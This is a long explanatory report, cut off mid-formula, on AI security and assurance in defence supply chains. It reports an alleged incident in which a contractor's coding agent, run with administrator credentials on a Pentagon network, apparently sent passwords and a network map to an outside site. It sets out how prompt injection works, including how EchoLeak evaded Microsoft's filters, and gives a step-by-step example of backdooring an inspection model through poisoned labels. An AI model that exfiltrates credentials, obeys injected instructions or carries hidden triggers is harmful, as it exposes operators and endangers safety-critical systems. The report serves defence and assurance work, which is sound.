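# Security and assurance of AI systems in defence supply chains

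## How defence suppliers use AI, and what can go wrong

A defence supply chain is the set of firms that design, make, move and maintain military equipment, together with the software and services they use. Prime contractors, at the top, sell finished aircraft, ships or missiles directly to a government. Subcontractors fill the tiers below, down to machine shops with a few dozen employees and the mills that supply their metal. Many of these firms now use artificial intelligence (AI), including language models that draft software and documents, image models that look for defects, and forecasting models that estimate when a part will fail or how many the customer will order. The largest buyer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, and its security rules apply to subcontractors as well as prime contractors.

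Commercial supply chains compete on cost and speed. *Developing DEFCHAIN* (Plevnik and Rupnik, 2026), which proposes a method for scoring cyber risk in military supply chains, argues that military ones have to keep working in a crisis and when opponents deliberately interfere. Deliberate interference matters for AI because a tool that works well on everyday data may do badly when someone is trying to make it fail.

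### One blade, from drawing to depot

A turbine blade for a fighter engine starts as a drawing, in which an engineer at the prime contractor sets its shape, alloy, cooling holes and tolerances. A foundry casts the blank, and a small machine shop follows the drawing and a process sheet to grind the root, the part that locks into the engine disc. An inspection station measures and photographs the finished blade and issues the record that allows it to be installed in an engine. Years later, a maintenance depot strips the engine down, and a mechanic decides whether the blade goes back in. Drawings and order forecasts go down the supply chain, measurements and certificates come back up, and service records return from the depot to the designer.

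AI can enter at any of these points. At the design stage, it mostly takes the form of assistants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace and Defense*, a report by the Aerospace Industries Association (a US trade body) and the consultancy Accenture, White and Schmidt (2025) describe engineers using AI software to catch design flaws early, and "co-pilots" that give engineering and manufacturing staff faster access to company data. They also recount an anecdote about an engineer who cut a week of coding to an afternoon.

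The purchasing department then needs a shop that can make the blade, is solvent and is not under foreign control. Screening software can search company records, news and delivery histories, and rank or flag the candidates. Its appeal is understandable, because many defence companies lack a clear view of their suppliers. PwC's *State of the ramp* (2026), a survey of senior executives run in May with the Aerospace Industries Association, found that only 58% of defence respondents said they had a clear view of at least their first tier of suppliers, compared with 73% in commercial aviation. Most defence respondents reported limited visibility further down.

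The machine shop has to guess how many blades the prime will order. Forecasting models can help, but the data they learn from is poor. In the same survey, 36% of primes said their forecasts had been below actual demand, while 72% of deeper suppliers and raw material producers said the forecasts they received had been too high. PwC attributes the pattern to hedging, with each tier padding the number before passing it on. A model trained on forecasts from the tier above would learn the padding along with the demand.

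At the inspection station, an image model trained on photographs of sound and defective blades can flag a blocked cooling hole or a surface crack for a human inspector. 32% of PwC's respondents listed quality technicians and inspectors among the workers whose scarcity limits production, so suppliers may be tempted to let the model clear blades without a human check.

AI probably has its longest history in depot maintenance. Models use running hours, temperatures and vibration readings to estimate how much life a part has left, and White and Schmidt say that the industry has used predictive analytics of this general kind for decades. More recently, one company in their report gave aircraft mechanics a language-model assistant that helps them diagnose faults, partly to capture what senior technicians know before they retire.

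### How far the tools have spread

The published figures on use come largely from trade associations and from firms that sell AI or advice about it, and they measure intentions better than practice. White and Schmidt report that 87% of respondents in the industry planned to increase spending on generative AI in 2025, and that 60% of executives expected to scale their generative AI across the whole organisation, up from 36% a year earlier. One executive told them, "2023 was a year of experimentation, 2024 was pilot, 2025 is production". The report also describes "pilot purgatory", in which projects work in a trial and then go no further. Accenture sells the services it recommends in the report, the companies in the examples are mostly anonymous, and the figures combine civil aerospace and defence.

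Other sources support the same conclusion but have similar weaknesses. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that aerospace and defence manufacturers were expanding their plans for AI tools that find suppliers. The finding comes from a December 2025 survey of 300 manufacturing leaders, about half of them from the sector. Xometry, which runs an online marketplace for machined parts, paid for the survey. techUK's *How defence organisations can modernise digital supply chains by adopting AI* (2026), a guest article by the contractor CACI, says that AI can, among other things, predict obsolescence and simulate a supplier's failure, but does not say who uses it for these purposes. The Aerospace Industries Association's *New AIA White Paper Outlines Vision for Agentic AI* announces a proposal to use AI agents (language models that can act through tools) in dealings between the Pentagon and its suppliers,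 which should not count as evidence that they are already in use.

*The AI-First Aerospace and Defense Company*, from the Boston Consulting Group (Zolotov, 2026), calls the industry's start with AI "slow and uneven". PwC's survey seems to support this, as 48% of respondents rated their digital tools for managing programmes as early-stage or worse.

It seems safe to conclude that large firms use AI assistants and maintenance forecasts in real work, but it is much less clear how much AI small machine shops use. Small firms have less to spend. In *Vital Signs 2026*, the National Defense Industrial Association's yearly survey, 51% of small businesses reported significant investment in plant or production lines over the past five years, against 67% of all private-sector respondents (Stewart, 2026). But a small shop may still acquire an AI tool through a routine software update, without deciding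 to. White and Schmidt note that many suppliers of planning, design and simulation software have already built AI into their products or are adding it quickly.

### The drawing and the rules that protect it

A foreign engine maker would learn a lot from the blade's drawing, even though it is not classified. The US government has a category for such material, controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that revises the Pentagon's purchasing rules on information security, defines CUI as information that the government, or a firm acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect with special handling.

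A contract clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general federal purchasing rules, sets out what a supplier must do with controlled unclassified information (CUI). The clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), applies to "covered defense information", which is roughly the CUI that belongs to a defence contract. This includes what the Pentagon marks and hands over, and also what the contractor collects or develops in doing the work. The clause's examples of technical information include engineering drawings, process sheets, manuals, data sets and source code. A shop that photographs thousands of military blades to train an inspection model may therefore be creating covered information.

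The clause imposes four duties that matter here.

- The contractor must protect its own systems to the standard of NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An earlier Pentagon order, which ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarises, holds contractors to Revision 2 of the standard, with its 110 requirements, even where a newer revision exists.
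- It must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, look for signs that covered information leaked, and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.
- If it uses an outside cloud service to store, process or transmit covered information, it must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government vets cloud services for its own use.
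- It must put the same clause into any subcontract whose work involves covered information, which is how the duties reach the machine shop. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial goods are exempt.

The meaning of "equivalent" was open to dispute until the Pentagon issued guidance. According to *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, a provider must either hold a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate or High level or have an outside assessor confirm that it complies with the whole Moderate baseline.

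The 2026 rewrite of the purchasing rules left all this in place. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that the surrounding text moved within the DFARS but the clause kept its number. The Department of War memo suspends the next phase of CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors comply, but keeps Revision 2 as the baseline.

The clause does not mention AI, but it applies to AI tools because it covers data and the systems that hold it. If the machine shop runs a language model on its own server and gives it the blade drawing, the server falls under NIST SP 800-171. If an employee uploads the drawing to a hosted assistant, the provider must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, because the assistant is an outside cloud service that processes covered information. Uploading it to an ordinary public chatbot would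 break the rule. It would probably also trigger the 72-hour reporting requirement, since the clause's definition of a compromise includes unintentional disclosure to unauthorised persons.

Small firms may not manage all this in practice. Half of the private-sector respondents in Stewart's survey named the burden and risk of compliance among their most pressing problems, up from 23% a year earlier. The question covered all government contracting requirements, so cybersecurity accounts for only some of the increase. Still, staff will be most tempted to use a free chatbot at firms that struggle to pay for an approved cloud service.

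### Leaks, tampering, loss and plain error

Security specialists sort harms to information systems into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the clause's definition of malicious software uses the same three terms.

The simplest way to leak confidential data is to paste a drawing into an AI tool. AI also makes an ordinary break-in more serious. An assistant is only useful to engineers or mechanics if it can access a large share of the firm's manuals, drawings and repair records, and an intruder who takes control of the assistant may gain the same access.

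Integrity fails when somebody alters data or a model. An altered inspection model could pass cracked blades, or a falsified service record could lead a maintenance model to wrongly predict that a part will last another thousand hours. These failures are harder to notice than theft or breakdown because the output looks normal. The reporting rule is of limited help because the 72 hours start at discovery, and a shop might discover that an inspection model was tampered with only when blades start to fail in service.

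Availability fails when a firm can no longer use the tool, whether because of a cyberattack, a bankruptcy, a change in the vendor's terms or a government order. The damage depends on what the firm gave up when it adopted the tool. A depot that introduced the mechanics' assistant because its senior technicians were retiring cannot call them back when the assistant stops working. A vendor's commercial decision to withdraw a product would not normally count as a cyber incident, so nobody would have to report it under the clause.

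AI systems can also fail without an attacker. An image model may miss a type of crack that was absent from its training photographs, and a language model may give a mechanic the wrong torque value in a confident tone. US procurement law largely leaves such cases to other rules. The definition of "supply chain risk" in the Department of War memo, which comes from statute, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. It excludes a model that makes mistakes without such interference, even though those mistakes can cause the same damage.

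Deliberate attacks on the model differ mainly in the stage they target. Developers train the model on data, users give it inputs, and someone makes a decision based on its output. Four terms refer to points in this process.

- Data poisoning happens at the start: an attacker alters the training data, for instance by labelling photographs of cracked blades as sound, so that the resulting model misbehaves.
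- A backdoor sits in the finished model as a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark on the blade.
- Evasion leaves the model as it is and alters an input, such as an image or a sensor reading, so that the model gives a wrong answer.
- Prompt injection also arrives with the input, as text in a document, web page or message that a language model reads and then follows as an instruction.

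An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model file. Where an attack enters largely determines who could have prevented it. Poisoning may happen at a company the machine shop has never heard of, while evasion and prompt injection come in through the shop's own camera or inbox.

Blocking external large language models (LLMs) is a popular and sensible way to keep drawings from leaking, but it does little about prompt injection. An aerospace executive told White and Schmidt, "We've blocked external LLMs and ensure all AI usage happens within a secure environment". An assistant inside that environment still reads quotations, manuals and emails written by outsiders, and any of these can contain an instruction.

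### Security and assurance

Security means protecting a system and its data against people who would misuse them. Assurance is broader and means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what is required under stated conditions. For the inspection model, the conditions might be a given alloy, camera and lighting, and cracks above a certain length. The evidence might be a trial on a set of blades where the shop had already established which ones were cracked by another method, such as X-ray.

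A supplier could meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 and still run an inspection model that misses one crack in ten, because the standard is for protecting information, not for checking a model's accuracy. A successful trial, in turn, means little if somebody could have replaced the model since, so a case for relying on the model needs security evidence as well as test results.

In RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, guest author Melina Beykou argues that firms buying AI products have little or no insight into the underlying training data, model or hosting services, and mostly assume trust when they should verify it. She expects the gap between trust and assurance to widen as components become easier to reuse and harder to inspect. She offers no measurements, but her argument fits the example of the machine shop that received its AI in a software update.

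Some large firms have started to close the gap for their own models. Under Rolls-Royce's 32-step Aletheia Framework, which covers both assurance and security, staff review models for bias, have subject experts validate the outputs, and secure the systems against cyber threats. White and Schmidt also describe companies working with aviation regulators and defence authorities on ways to certify AI in aircraft and defence systems, which one executive described as the next challenge. The work they describe does not cover a model that inspects blades in a machine shop, although defective blades that the model misses could end up in the engines of the same aircraft.

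## A contractor's coding agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a sensitive Pentagon system, where it ran for two months. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code. The central allegation, which *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to unnamed sources, is that the agent appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture, the consultancy that co-published White and Schmidt's report, denies wrongdoing.

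If the sources are right, the contractor wanted routine coding done faster and gave the agent the access it needed, so nobody had to break into the network.

### What WIRED's sources allege

Several intelligence agencies share the system, which holds controlled unclassified information (CUI). It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which connects to the internet behind heavy security. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes the system as a production environment, meaning the live system rather than a test copy.

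The contractor reportedly wanted to automate writing code and setting up cloud servers, and gave the agent their own login credentials to do this. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), this gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login's security controls. The agent then wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. It needed the internet for this work, and at some point it apparently sent the contractor's login details, along with passwords and a NIPRNet map, to an outside website.

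WIRED did not name the website. IBTimes UK reports that NIST had previously flagged it as high-risk because of a vulnerability that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. The problem was identified and fixed after about two months. The sources also told WIRED that Accenture did not initially report the matter to the government. According to TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat*, Accenture employees did not treat the connection as severe or urgent once they knew of it.

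Two outside experts explained to WIRED why this would matter on an unclassified network. Matt Triner, who founded the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, said that a network map helps an attacker pick out important assets and see how systems connect. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, was more worried about the code. Developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to the classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, which have no connection to outside networks. Williams warned that malicious code could behave normally during the test and do something else after the move. According to The Vanguard USA, WIRED said there is no indication that hackers got into a classified system.

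All four of these accounts retell the same WIRED article, so their agreement does not corroborate it. Retelling has also made some details sound more certain. TechRadar describes the credential leak as confirmed, whereas the other three say only that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials. It is better to rely on the more cautious wording.

### What Accenture denies, and what is unknown

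Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who investigated. IBTimes UK points out that Accenture also did not clarify whether the denial covers the reported connection and data transmission. "Without merit" could mean that no agent ever ran on the system, or that one did but nobody broke a rule or lost anything important.

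The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids users to bypass authentication or monitoring without permission. The policy could give Anthropic grounds to close an account, but it would not have prevented the contractor from entering a password.

Several important facts remain unknown:

- **Exploitation.** There is no public evidence that anyone used the credentials or the map, or that an attacker exploited the website's vulnerability. One source told WIRED that somebody might now be able to log in unnoticed. That depends on whether the credentials alone were enough to log in from outside, and on how soon somebody changed them.
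- **The cause.** If the agent did send the data, it may have been following an instruction that an attacker had planted. It may equally have sent the credentials as an ordinary step in its task, for instance to log in to an outside tool.
- **The reporting duty.** WIRED's sources say that Accenture should have reported within 72 hours. Triner agreed that an incident like this is "absolutely one that would need to be reported", and added that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. But the defence procurement clause behind the 72-hour rule covers incidents affecting a contractor's own covered systems, covered defence information, or support that the Pentagon has designated as operationally critical. The system here was apparently the Pentagon's. Whether the clause applied has not become public.

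This is weak evidence for a claim about Accenture but better evidence for a general point about access. The alleged steps are not technically difficult, so anyone with an administrator's password and a personal subscription to a coding agent could repeat them.

### Why an agent changes the risk

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, often many times before anyone looks. Three properties of agents affect the risk of leaks.

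- **It inherits its user's permissions.** An agent that works under an administrator's login can do whatever the administrator can do. The system's records will normally show the administrator's name, so a security team may not notice that software is doing the work.
- **It reads text written by strangers.** Coding involves looking things up, and a coding agent may read web pages, error reports, documentation and other people's code in the course of one task.
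- **It can send data out.** Uploading a file is the obvious way, but merely requesting a web page can be enough, because the address of the page can itself contain data.

The first property can cause harm without any attacker. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* describes an example at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent called Cursor, running an Anthropic model, had access to the live system and deleted the company's database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and a human administrator making the same mistake would rarely be as fast.

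Using a personal account adds a separate risk. The model behind a coding agent usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the code and files the agent reads are routinely sent there. A company's contract can limit what the vendor does with them, but someone using a personal account has accepted the vendor's standard terms. If the contractor did use a personal account on a live system, some of the system's contents probably reached Anthropic even if the model worked correctly, and regardless of what happened with the third-party website.

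How an organisation connects a model therefore matters as much as which model it picks. The Pentagon had deployed Claude before it barred its staff from using it. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this deployment was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It appeared only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. The agent in WIRED's account had administrator rights and an internet connection.

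### How prompt injection produces a leak

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, and the files and web pages the agent opens as a single stream of text. Developers can label outside material as data and train the model to give priority to the user. These measures help, but the model still has no fully reliable way to tell a genuine command from text that imitates one.

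Suppose a programmer at the prime contractor asks an agent to repair the software that reads blade measurements from the inspection station. The agent searches the web for an error message and opens a forum page. Somebody has added an instruction to the page for coding assistants to include the contents of a local password file in their next web request. If the agent follows it, it can open the file because the programmer can, and it can send the contents because it needs web access for its work. Each action looks normal on its own, and the programmer may get a working repair and suspect nothing.

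Removing any one of the three properties breaks this sequence. An agent that reads only trusted text never reads the injected instruction, an agent without access to secrets has nothing to leak, and an agent with no outside connection cannot send out what it finds. Cutting the outside connection protects only confidentiality, however. An injected instruction could still make an isolated agent delete files or write a flaw into the code, which is close to the danger Williams described.

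The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails, chats and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal files. Text in the email then instructed the model to put the most sensitive information it had been given into the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out as part of the address.

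Microsoft had defences against this, and the researchers got past each of them. A filter was supposed to catch injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as if it were addressed to its human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed links in a less common notation. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

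EchoLeak, a laboratory finding in a commercial product, shows that the sequence can work against a large vendor's widely used assistant despite several layers of protection. It is not evidence of how often attackers succeed against defence firms. Copilot could only search and answer in this case, whereas a coding agent can also run programs, which gives an attacker more ways to extract data through an injected instruction.

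### Controls and their costs

AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, doubts that any set of controls is enough and expects organisations to struggle to fully resolve problems that stem from the model's design. It advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical environments. Following this advice would certainly have prevented the alleged leak, but it would also rule out most coding agents, since running code is a large part of what they are for. Organisations that still want the tools have five main controls, each of which acts at a different point in the sequence that WIRED's sources describe.

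**Approved accounts** address the first step, when the contractor connects a personal subscription. The organisation provides a vetted tool under its own contract and blocks the others. Blocking is essential because a written rule only stops people who follow it. The burden on developers depends on whether the approved tool is any good, or exists at all. Pentagon officials wrote in a call for solutions released on 19 February, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon seeks AI-enabled coding tools*, that their software developers lacked standardised, department-wide access to AI coding tools that are commonplace in the commercial sector. They said this gap limited productivity and slowed the delivery of mission-critical software. Developers without such access have a reason to bring their own tools. Approval also does not change the agent's three properties, so an approved agent with an administrator's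 password could leak the same data.

At the next step, the handover of the contractor's login, the agent could instead get **its own narrow credentials**, for example an account that can edit only one code repository for a few hours. If the agent had sent those credentials to the website, whoever found them could have done little with them, and only for a short time. They might not have been able to reach the network map at all. A separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the contractor's in the records. However, somebody has to decide what access each task requires, and the agent stops whenever it needs more. One of the contractor's reported aims was to create cloud servers, which requires fairly broad rights, so narrow credentials would have made this part of the job slower or left it to a person.

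**Limits on outgoing traffic** can stop a leak as it happens by letting the agent contact only listed addresses. A request to any other address fails, whether it results from planted instructions or an honest mistake. But the agent reportedly needed the internet to do its work, and a short list would cut it off from documentation and software packages. Keeping checked copies of both inside the network restores some of the agent's usefulness, but someone has to maintain them. Data can also leak through an approved service, as happened in EchoLeak.

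**Logging** might have cut the two months to a few days if somebody had been reading the records, though it would not have stopped the agent from sending anything. A full record of the agent's inputs and commands would also help settle the present dispute by showing whether the agent ran on the system, what it sent, and whether a planted instruction came first. Logging hardly affects the agent's usefulness. It mainly requires storage and staff time, and the logs need protection because they will contain passwords and code.

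**Human approval** can be required at several points, and its effect depends heavily on what the person approves. If the agent had to ask before each command or outside connection, the contractor had a chance to refuse the transmission. But an agent that asks a hundred times a day loses much of its speed, and its user is likely to start clicking "yes" without reading. Approving only the finished code is less tiresome and might catch a flaw of the kind Williams feared. It would not have protected the credentials, which went out while the agent was working and need not have appeared in the code.

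Narrow credentials and limits on outgoing traffic look like the most dependable of the five measures. Neither requires a person or a filter to recognise a malicious instruction, which EchoLeak's victims would have failed to do. They also restrict the agent the most, so an organisation in a hurry will be tempted to relax them.

### The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software

The Pentagon issued rules on this subject shortly before WIRED's report. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed them on 31 August and that they took effect on 8 September. The rules are in *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War [DoW], 2026), an internal instruction that covers software generally, from purchasing to testing. Its part on AI calls AI-assisted development a "significant force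 multiplier" and encourages Pentagon organisations to use it, under several conditions.

- Nobody may enter non-public Pentagon information, including code, configuration scripts and descriptions of infrastructure, into a generative AI service unless the service resides on the department's own information systems and has approval for use there.
- The vendor of an approved service must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train public or outside models. The service must also allow designated authorities to audit and monitor its use.
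- Developers remain fully accountable for code that they generate with AI. Such code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve changes to any function that is critical to security or safety.
- Each software effort must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that it used to generate or test software.

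Other parts of the instruction are relevant to the case, though they don't mention AI. Pentagon organisations must keep an automated inventory of their commercial software and subscriptions, linked to monitoring tools that detect unauthorised software. They must treat the automated systems that build and release software as critical infrastructure. Subscription terms must comply with earlier guidance that prohibits unapproved click-through licences, the type of agreement that usually governs a personal account.

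These rules would forbid the conduct that WIRED's sources describe. A personal Claude Code account is not an approved service on a Pentagon system, and an agent can hardly write code for a live system without processing some of it. If the required inventory and monitoring worked as intended, they should also have revealed the agent well before two months.

The instruction is much weaker on what an approved agent may do. It does not mention AI agents or prompt injection. It requires software that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates to follow "least privilege", the principle that each user or program gets only the access it needs. The definition of covered software is broad enough that a careful official could apply this to the coding agent itself, but the instruction does not specifically require a team to give the agent its own credentials or restrict its outgoing traffic. Developers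 must be trained in common flaws in AI-generated code and in writing prompts that produce secure code, but the prescribed topics do not include text that hijacks the tool. A separate Pentagon guide on AI cybersecurity, which approved tools must satisfy, may fill some of these gaps.

The incident may also have ended before the instruction took effect. WIRED's sources place it earlier in 2026, but its dates are not public.

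The DoW instruction applies to the military departments, the defence agencies and the Pentagon's other organisational units. It does not list contractors, so it is also unclear how far it applies to them. This may not matter much in the alleged case, because the system was on the Pentagon's network. The organisation responsible for the system had to enforce the rules there, and could make following them a condition of access for anyone who logged in.

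When a supplier writes military software on its own computers, the instruction does not directly govern the work. The supplier is instead bound by its contract and the procurement clause on covered defence information. The Pentagon's own developers may use only AI services that reside on the department's systems, while a contractor may send covered information to an outside cloud service that meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. A contractor's programmer could therefore run a coding agent on a commercial cloud, with broad access to the firm's files and the open internet, and the instruction's rules on AI would apply to the resulting code only when a Pentagon organisation received it.

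## Hidden backdoors in models: the TrojAI programme

The controls on the coding agent in WIRED's account all act while somebody is using the tool. A backdoor enters a model earlier, usually during training. A machine shop could keep its inspection model on an isolated server with full logging, and the model could still contain a backdoor that somebody planted before the shop received it.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, worked on this problem through its TrojAI programme, named after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what the research teams tried and what remains unsolved.

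### From a mislabelled photograph to a backdoor

Suppose the machine shop wants a model that sorts photographs of turbine blades into "sound" and "cracked". It pays a contractor to photograph and label 10,000 blades, of which 1,000 are cracked. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of such attacks, divide them into four stages, which would look like this in the shop's case:

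1. **Data collection.** The attacker gets a job with the contractor, or bribes somebody who works there.
2. **Poisoning.** The attacker takes 200 photographs of cracked blades, adds a small blue dot beside the serial number in each, and changes the label from "cracked" to "sound".
3. **Contamination.** The shop trains its model. Training compares the model's answer for each photograph with the label, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) to reduce the error. In 800 photographs, a visible crack goes with the label "cracked". In the other 200 it goes with "sound", and the dot is the only thing that consistently sets them apart. The model can get both groups right by learning that a crack means "cracked" unless there is a dot.
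4. **Deployment.** The shop installs the model. Anyone who wants a cracked blade to pass puts a blue dot on it.

In a simplified example, the model adds up points and labels a blade "cracked" if the total is above zero. A visible crack adds 4 points, and the model has learned to subtract 9 for a dot. A cracked blade without a dot scores 4 and fails inspection, but one with a dot scores −5 and passes.

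Large networks can memorise an exception like this without getting noticeably worse at anything else, which Zhao and colleagues give as one reason deep learning is vulnerable to poisoning. The attacker also needs little control over how the model is built. In the threat model of *SCR* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned images, the attacker contributes data but cannot influence the victim's choice of model or training method.

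Someone checking the labels could catch this attack, because 200 visibly cracked blades are marked as sound. Reese and colleagues review attacks that are harder to detect. In "clean-label" attacks, no single training image looks suspicious. Other attacks leave the images unaltered and use something already in them, such as a red car, as the trigger.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Before relying on the model, the shop would normally test it on photographs kept out of training and count the correct answers. If none of these photographs shows a blue dot, a backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one. If a test set of 2,000 included two photographs of cracked blades with dots, the score would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, which most people would put down to chance.

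A backdoor can even raise the model's test score. If the shop sets aside a fifth of the contractor's photographs for testing, about 40 of the 200 poisoned ones will probably be among them, with their false labels. The model classifies these blades as sound, which matches the labels, so the shop counts the wrong answers as correct.

Experiments with simple image models show that a backdoor can have little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the trigger worked on between 96.7% and 100% of the images that carried it. The largest loss of accuracy on ordinary images was 3.3 percentage points, in a model whose training data was 20% poisoned. On the easier of the two datasets, handwritten digits, accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 points. The images were tiny pictures of digits and clothes, and few attackers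 could poison a fifth of a real dataset, so the figures are better evidence that a backdoor can be hard to notice than that one is easy to plant.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

IARPA assumed that the buyer has the finished model and often little or nothing else, because another company trained it. The research teams therefore had to write software that takes a model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. Methods for finding poisoned items in training data were mostly outside the programme's scope. The 2022 extension added the goal of removing backdoors, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

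NIST, the standards institute behind the contractors' security requirements, ran the tests with several partners. For each round they trained a set of models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and divided it into three parts. They published one for the teams to practise on, kept a second secret for scoring, and held back a third to check whether teams had merely tuned their software to the scoring set. The teams' software ran on NIST's machines without an internet connection, so the teams could not examine the secret models by hand. In some of the later rounds, teams got only two models to practise on, one clean and one with a backdoor.

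Adding up the datasets that Reese and colleagues list gives the following totals.

| Type of model | Number of models | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing (smaller models) | 6,882 | Judging sentiment, picking out names, answering questions |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Spotting malicious PDF files and network traffic |
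| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | Steering an agent through a simulated world |
| Object detection | 918 | Locating several objects in one picture |
| Large language models | 194 | Continuing text, following instructions |
| **Total** | **19,264** | |

Large language models make up 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, so the programme's evidence about them is much more limited than its evidence about image models.

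The triggers became more sophisticated over time. Early ones were coloured shapes that changed how a model classified an image. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, while others changed the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others. One group of backdoored language models answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product.

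NIST also had to change how it scored the teams. It first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that assigns 90% probability to the wrong answer receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that assigns 99.99% receives 9.2. Teams responded by capping their detectors' confidence, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at finding backdoors. NIST then switched to ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

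### Looking for traces in the weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights. In weight analysis, a team looks for this change without running the model. The team starts with a collection of models known to be clean or poisoned. For each one, it calculates summary figures, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and measures of the structure of the layer's weight matrix. It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these figures, and applies it to the suspect model.

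The method works better when the team has a trusted copy of the model that the suspect model was built from. Many developers fine-tune a public model, which means they train it further on their own data. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, where a backdoor is easier to see. Some teams also sorted the weights before comparing them, because two networks can contain the same units in a different order.

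Weight analysis is fast, and it did best on small models with a good set of reference models. It has trouble in three situations:

- **No common origin.** When developers train each model from scratch, the weights differ widely for innocent reasons, and there is no original to subtract.
- **Very large models.** The trace of the backdoor becomes statistically insignificant among billions of weights.
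- **Spare capacity.** A large network with an easy task has many weights that it hardly needs, and a backdoor can spread out among them.

Spare capacity could be a problem for the machine shop, because telling cracked blades from sound ones is fairly easy for a large, general-purpose image model. If the shop adapts such a model, its best chance of finding a backdoor is probably to compare the adapted model with a trusted copy of the original, assuming the original was clean.

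### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor by calculating the smallest change to an image that forces the model to give a particular answer. This change is usually fairly large for an ordinary model, but a backdoor provides a shortcut, so a very small change is enough.

A well-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Reese and colleagues count among the seminal defences for image models. For each possible answer, the software looks for the mask m and the pattern p that minimise

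L(f((1 − m)x + mp), target) + λ|m|

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **x** is a clean photograph, represented as a list of pixel values. The software uses many photographs and averages the result.
- **m** is the mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely.
- **p** is the pattern, meaning the colours that go where the mask allows. The expression (1 − m)x + mp is therefore the photograph with the candidate trigger pasted on.
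- **f** is the model, and f(…) is its answer for the altered photograph.
- **target** is the answer that the software is trying to force, for example "sound".
- **L** is the loss, a number that is close to zero when the model gives the target answer and grows as the model moves away from it.
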